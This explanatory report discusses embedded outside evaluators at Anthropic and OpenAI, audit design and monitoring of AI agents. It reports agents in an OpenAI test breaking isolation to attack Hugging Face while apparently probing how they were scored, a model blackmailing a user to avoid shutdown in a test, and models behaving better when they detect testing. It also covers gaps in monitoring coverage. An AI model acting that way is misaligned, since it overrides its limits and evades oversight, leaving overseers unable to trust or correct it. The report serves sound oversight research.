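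Assessing several companies together has an advantage over reviewing one company's report. Anthropic decides which arguments to make in its own risk reports, and a reviewer mostly judges those arguments. For the four-company report, METR set the question and could ask it of every participant. METR also stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the companies chose to take part, so the report can't be used to judge developers that didn't. A month is also a short time to understand how four large companies use their agents.

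### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers spent two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total.

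*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

If the three investigators had each read one message a minute for ten hours a day, they would have got through only about 10,800 messages in six days, or 15 percent of the total. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

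Mother Jones treats this as a reason to doubt that the study is complete, which seems right. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) Investigators don't need to read every message to establish that hundreds of agents took part, but they can't rule out that a few agents did something worse in a part of the record nobody read. Future investigations will face the same difficulty, because agents can produce records much faster than people can read them.

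Still, the investigation gave the public an outside account of a serious failure within about six weeks, while investigators of a factory fire may take years. It was fast partly because agents leave written records of much of what they do. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since they had no legal power to demand documents or question staff.

Outside testing can itself cause incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two external testing partners had found cases in which their testing setups let models act outside the intended boundaries. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability, so a careless tester can create the danger the test was meant to measure. Assessors can also be targets of theft. METR reports in a list of its publications that attackers stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes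 they reached no sensitive information. Developers therefore have some good reasons to limit what assessors can see, though the same limits can hide embarrassing facts.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until late 2026, outside evaluators usually worked with AI developers on a single report or test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed keeping evaluators inside AI companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes the program Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

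Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

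METR is the only assessor with this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the assessor can dispute in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. The tiers let Anthropic try out an assessor before trusting it with more, but assessors in the first tier are in a weak position because they need the company's permission to publish criticism and its goodwill to move up.

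Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Both arrangements involve continuous access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can penalize it. Anthropic chose METR, which can't order the company to do anything. Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its findings, so its influence depends on whether customers, employees, investors or governments act on them.

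The number of assessors is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security company, welcomes the program as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell's objection is reasonable, but a small team can be useful if it chooses well what to examine. A nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors, but they are supported by regional specialists and detailed procedures, and METR's team has had little time to build similar support.

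Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and the developers also want to hire those people, which may be why the team is small. Money may not be the constraint, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's proposal by promising that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published principles for their work ten days later, including that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired weakness can help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company broke its own rules, because attackers couldn't exploit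 such a finding.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
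| METR | Unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behavior and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

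(In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful results.)

Assessors' independence depends on the terms of their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, according to terms quoted by thezvi, a newsletter on AI. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

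Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December. They accept no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI granted them. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.

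The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers often use their newest models internally before release, so the public may learn nothing about the models that most need checking. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. Transluce can therefore bypass the company's executives, as INPO can in nuclear power. But rival utilities and an insurer also see INPO's ratings, whereas only the committee would see Transluce's findings on internal models.

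Goodfire is the least independent of OpenAI. It will help the company find and fix problems during training, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor. The newsletter thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may still make models safer, but a firm that helps correct a training run would be checking its own work if it later assessed the resulting model.

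### Is this employee-like access?

Critics immediately said that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

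Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason involved improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, the dismissals may make other employees, including those it has approved for interviews, more cautious with assessors.

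OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

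The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is a better defense of the program as a first step than of the promise. An assessor who wants to know whether a particular test works may not need to read the whole company's messages. But assessors can't request a document without knowing it exists, and informal conversations are one of the main ways to find out.

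The choice of subjects may limit these assessments more than access does. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois's auditors will have to check this from 2028. OpenAI's assessors will instead examine harder scientific questions, such as whether a model could hide its intentions. Those questions may matter more for safety, but their answers will be more open to dispute.

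### First reports and the missing measure of safety

By late November 2026, no report had clearly come from either embedded program. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it's unclear from METR's list of publications whether the embedded team wrote them. The first appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the program. At OpenAI, Apollo had barely begun and Transluce hadn't started.

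The earlier assessments weaken the claim that outside scrutiny is impractical. Companies gave outsiders unredacted documents, unreleased models and raw chains of thought, and the outsiders published criticism without revealing confidential details. But the companies consented to all of this, so it doesn't show that a developer would give the same help to an assessor looking for grounds to stop a profitable release.

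There is also some evidence that assessments change what companies write, as when Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure on Opus 4. Showing that they make the companies' models safer would require a different kind of measurement. METR assessed agents inside OpenAI in February and March 2026 and tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the Hugging Face attack still happened in July. Frequent contact with a capable assessor therefore doesn't guarantee that a serious incident will be avoided, though the assessments may still have been useful, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

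Counting incidents won't easily show whether embedded assessors reduce them. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack. If embedded assessors look harder for such incidents, the recorded number may rise even while the true number falls, as can happen with injury logs after an inspection. Developers also constantly change their models, monitoring and number of agents, so a fall couldn't safely be credited to the assessors. Researchers would need a count that stays consistent as scrutiny increases, and some developers or projects without embedded assessors for comparison.

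## Which inspection arrangements could transfer to AI developers

Much of the case for outside assessment of AI developers rests on experience in other industries, where inspection worked under particular conditions. Gujarat's auditors could measure the dust in a chimney, and California's workplace inspectors could fine the firms they visited. An arrangement that worked well in those industries may fail with AI developers if it depends on a condition that doesn't hold for them.

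### A measurable standard

Much of what an auditor would check at an AI developer is in the company's records. If a company promised to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons before release, its logs should show which version it tested, when, and the score. Software can record this automatically, so the auditor may have better evidence than a factory inspector who has to ask when staff last tested the fire alarm.

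But model safety has no equivalent of Gujarat's legal limit on dust. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 critique by the UK's AI Security Institute of tests for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, a model threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. Such a test can show what a model might do, but not how often.

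Results also depend on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluation reports state which claim the test setup was meant to support. Two teams that test the same model with different harnesses may get different scores without either making a mistake. If they use the same harness, its flaws affect both teams' results.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to narrow the problem. Instead of asking whether a model is safe, evaluators would try to verify or falsify specific claims by its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the company's control over it or its successors:

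1. Training didn't give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo is now assessing these claims at OpenAI. One log entry could disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but confirming it would take complete logs and a search that missed nothing. Evaluators also have to judge whether the tests were strong enough. Even so, specific claims are easier to audit than a general assurance, because readers can see which claim failed.

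### Models that recognize tests

AI models can recognize tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody designed them to. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for the scripts that would grade them and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Awareness of being tested rose from 1–2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it, which suggests that models behave well in tests partly because they recognize them.

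Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks when it does not detect that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it detects one test in five, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 4 percent, which is close to the true rate. If it detects nine in ten, they will measure 0.5 percent.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who warns that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more reassuring, telling NPR there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal. Such evidence will be harder to gather if later models recognize most tests.

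The closest equivalent to testing a car on the road is examining records of a model's real work inside the company. Apollo Research (2026) also recommends "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. In a separate post, Apollo Research argues for assessing the training run, including earlier versions of the model and the signals that rewarded it. Evaluators might then discover that training encouraged bad behavior even if the finished model hides it.

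### Access and the four assurance levels

Companies in other industries routinely show secrets to outsiders under contract, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Charnock and colleagues argue that having outsiders work on site can improve security, because a company can control its own machines more easily than files it has sent elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

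But an AI developer may have more to lose from a leak than most inspected companies, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original and the thief can run it without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. Evaluators also see the company mainly through its own software, so they may not know what they haven't been shown. For example, they might approve the public version of a model and never learn about an internal version with broader permissions.

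Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and limited internal information | Much of what the company states about its training and practices | Yes |
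| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and staff interviews | Less, because the auditor reruns some internal tests, but a determined deception could succeed | Expected by mid-2026, given better protocols and common methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internal workings of all models, with authority to examine any concern | Little, because the audit is meant to address deliberate deception | Not yet |
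| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, computing hardware and governance | Almost nothing, because the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, though METR's continuing access resembles a higher level.

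The first two levels can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. An AAL-2 audit might well have exposed an honest mistake like Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. It would offer much less protection against a company like PIP, whose staff hid the evidence before auditors arrived. A reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell how much protection the audit offers against fraud, so an Illinois audit report would be more useful if it named its level.

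### Independence

Both the conflict of interest and its remedies are familiar from other industries. A regulator can assign an auditor to an AI developer as easily as to a polluter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends that developers not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

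These conditions are harder to meet in a small field. Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The joint group seems to conflict with the Forum's rule on other business. METR doesn't take fees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship" with developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with developers' employees.

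The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A longer disclosure form could fix those gaps. He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. This problem is more serious because no disclosure rule can solve it, though a legal right of access could.

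### Competent auditors

Independent experts are scarce in other industries as well as in AI. INPO borrows staff from nuclear plants to inspect other plants. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked in both nuclear power and AI evaluation, told NPR that competent people will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors by specialty, with a separate body to oversee them, as in financial auditing.

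The field is still very small. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen organizations worldwide. The work is also expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that running several agents through a single benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars, excluding the cost of engineers.

Evaluators may be shorter of time than of staff. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five for its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model, narrowed the scope to fit, and received four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said 10 to 14 days' notice is common.

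Inspectors need enough notice as well as enough staff. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team of five spends 20 business days on each model. That would take 3,000 working days a year, or about 14 full-time people, for one area of risk. Four areas would need about 55 people. Finding that many specialists would be hard but possible, but extra staff can't complete a two-week experiment if the company allows only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

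### Speed of change

Banks change their investments daily, so regulators keep examiners on site all year. AI developers could be easier to monitor in some respects, because their systems leave detailed records that software can check continuously.

But small changes can matter more in AI. Turning on a new tool or loosening a filter can make a system more dangerous without any change to the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, if an audit assumed that a model couldn't use the internet, the finding would expire when the company connected it.

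A yearly audit of the kind Illinois requires is better suited to matters that change slowly, such as who can delay a release or how staff report safety concerns. The resident inspector is a better precedent for models and their safeguards, which change faster. A company can give evaluators a standing right to investigate, with extra reviews after a major release or incident.

### Consequences and government inspectors

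AI developers have reasons to take criticism seriously. A company could lose customers over a bad report, and an accident at one developer could bring stricter rules for all of them. Nuclear utilities fear an accident at any American plant for a similar reason. But an assessor invited by a company can't delay a release, and the company may gain far more from releasing a model than it would lose in fines.

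Bank supervision is one model for stronger consequences. Charnock and colleagues cite Werbach and Conti-Brown (2026) among the papers that argue for learning from industries with on-site reviews. A bank-style arrangement for AI would keep examiners at each large developer. If a developer ignored a finding, the examiners' agency could order changes or restrict the developer's growth. Lending in Dallas became riskier after most of the supervisors left, which is a good reason to take this model seriously. The Silicon Valley Bank case shows that the agency also has to act on what its examiners find.

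The strongest arguments for government inspectors concern their power to impose penalties and gain access. The trials in which inspections reduced workplace injuries all involved agencies that could impose fines. With suitable legal authority, inspectors could enter without an invitation and choose what to examine. UK AISI lists independence in choosing which risks to test as one benefit of evaluations by governments and other third parties.

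Governments would struggle to match AI companies' salaries when hiring inspectors, and a government that wants its own companies to win a technological race may not want strict ones. A mixed system seems more practical. The law would guarantee access, and an agency would assign private specialists and decide how to act on their findings. The European Commission's power to appoint experts for its own evaluations is already close to this.

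### How the design proposals compare

Apollo focuses on what evaluators should test, Charnock and colleagues on how to run an embedded assessment, and the Forum on the terms evaluators should demand.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to assess | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions, and whether models behave as intended | Claims about subversion | Risks, serious incidents and company practices |
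| Access | Equal to staff who do similar work; the company must explain any refusal | Equal to an employee's | Equal to highly privileged employees', with private conversations with staff |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Public reports on the claims | Findings and evidence, with narrow redactions decided within a time limit |
| Response to findings | A senior employee must respond; serious concerns go to the board and, in time, to government | Findings should affect decisions about development | Direct contact with the board; protection from retaliation |

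Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and report their progress. The proposal resembles the public repair plans of the Bangladesh Accord, although no buyer would be obliged to stop buying from a developer that fell behind.

Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives outside assessments a more modest role, as a complement to companies' own assessments of what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. According to the report, outsiders can confirm results, bring different methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate". This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it lets the developer decide when an outside check is appropriate. Outsiders who only confirm internal tests may also miss whatever those tests missed.

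None of these proposals fully settles who checks the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest by asking developers to host several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

### The Gujarat reform applied to an Illinois audit

Gujarat's reform offers a direct answer, because a separate body rechecked the auditors' readings. Illinois's SB 315 requires none of the reform's four parts.

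| Part of the reform | What SB 315 requires | What an equivalent might be |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The developer chooses | A state agency draws from a list of qualified auditors without conflicts |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | The developer pays, though the fee can't depend on the result | A levy on developers pays a standard fee |
| Backchecks of 20 percent of readings | None | A second team rechecks a random fifth of the auditor's conclusions |
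| Bonus for accuracy | None | The pool pays extra when auditors find planted faults |

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Auditors would then no longer be paid directly by the company they audit. But developers as a group might still prefer lenient auditors, so a public agency would have to appoint them.

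The backcheck is the hardest part to apply to AI developers. Suppose an audit reaches 40 conclusions and a second team draws eight at random to recheck. To check a conclusion that the company tested a model before release, the team would go back to the original logs. To check a test score, it would rerun the test on a saved copy of the model with the same settings. If the auditor had wrongly approved four of the 40 conclusions, the team would have a 61 percent chance of drawing at least one of them, but only a 20 percent chance if there were a single wrong approval.

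Having a second team check an auditor's work requires the developer to preserve the model, settings and logs that the auditor used. SB 315 lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking, so the second team would need its own access on site.

Rerunning a test can't show whether it reliably catches bad behavior. Redwood Research describes two ways to find out. Evaluators can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or they can plant bad behavior in similar models and see whether the test catches it. If an auditor found eight of ten planted flaws, the chance of detection (d) would be roughly 0.8 for flaws of that kind, though ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate. Redwood argues that current exercises of this sort don't yet provide strong evidence that the tests are reliable. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that emerge during training.

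With so few developers, Illinois couldn't reliably rank auditors by accuracy as Gujarat did, so paying auditors for finding planted faults would make more sense. Backchecks would be the easiest part to introduce first, because developers could keep choosing their auditors. There is tentative evidence from Gujarat that backchecks help even when companies choose their own auditors.

### Indicators and how developers could game them

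Performance indicators could provide some oversight between audits. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine whether monitoring covers the important activity of internal agents, whether it reliably flags harm, and whether staff review what it flags. A developer could report a number for each of these every quarter.

| Indicator | How a developer could game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
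| Serious incidents per million agent tasks | Define "serious" narrowly, look less hard, or add many trivial tasks to the total | An outside team classifies a random sample of events |
| Share of agent activity under monitoring | Leave risky systems out of the total, or count a weak monitor as coverage | Evaluators plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors flag |
| Time taken to fix findings | Close easy findings first, downgrade hard ones, or declare a repair without testing it | Report the age of open findings, and count only repairs that an outsider confirms |

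A high overall monitoring rate can be misleading. If agents take 10 million actions a day and monitors check 9.9 million, coverage is 99 percent, but the 100,000 unchecked actions might include every action that can change the next model's training data. A developer should therefore report coverage separately for its agents' most powerful permissions.

Average repair times can mislead in a similar way. If a company has fixed nine of ten findings in five days each, but the other has been open for 200 days, its average for completed repairs is still five days.

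Incident counts are the riskiest numbers to tie to bonuses or penalties, because doing so would discourage a company from looking for incidents. Regulators could instead penalize concealment and use the count to decide where to investigate.

### How little a clean record would prove

Even perfectly honest indicators wouldn't show directly whether inspection prevents catastrophes. Suppose every developer has the same yearly chance, p, of causing one, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of 300 developer-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the clean record can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

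(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, the true rate could therefore still be almost 1 percent a year. Five developers would need 60 years to accumulate that record, whereas an industry with 100 sites could do it in three. Even at a rate of 1 percent a year, five developers would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five developers.

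The assumptions make the record look more informative than it would be. Developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so one unnoticed flaw could affect several of them at once. Their models also change so quickly that years without an accident today may be weak evidence that the models of 2030 will be safe.

Researchers can learn much faster from failures they create on purpose. If evaluators plant 300 independent harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work and the monitors flag every one, the same formula puts the miss rate below about 1 percent. That test might take a week instead of 60 years, but the result applies only to actions like those planted.
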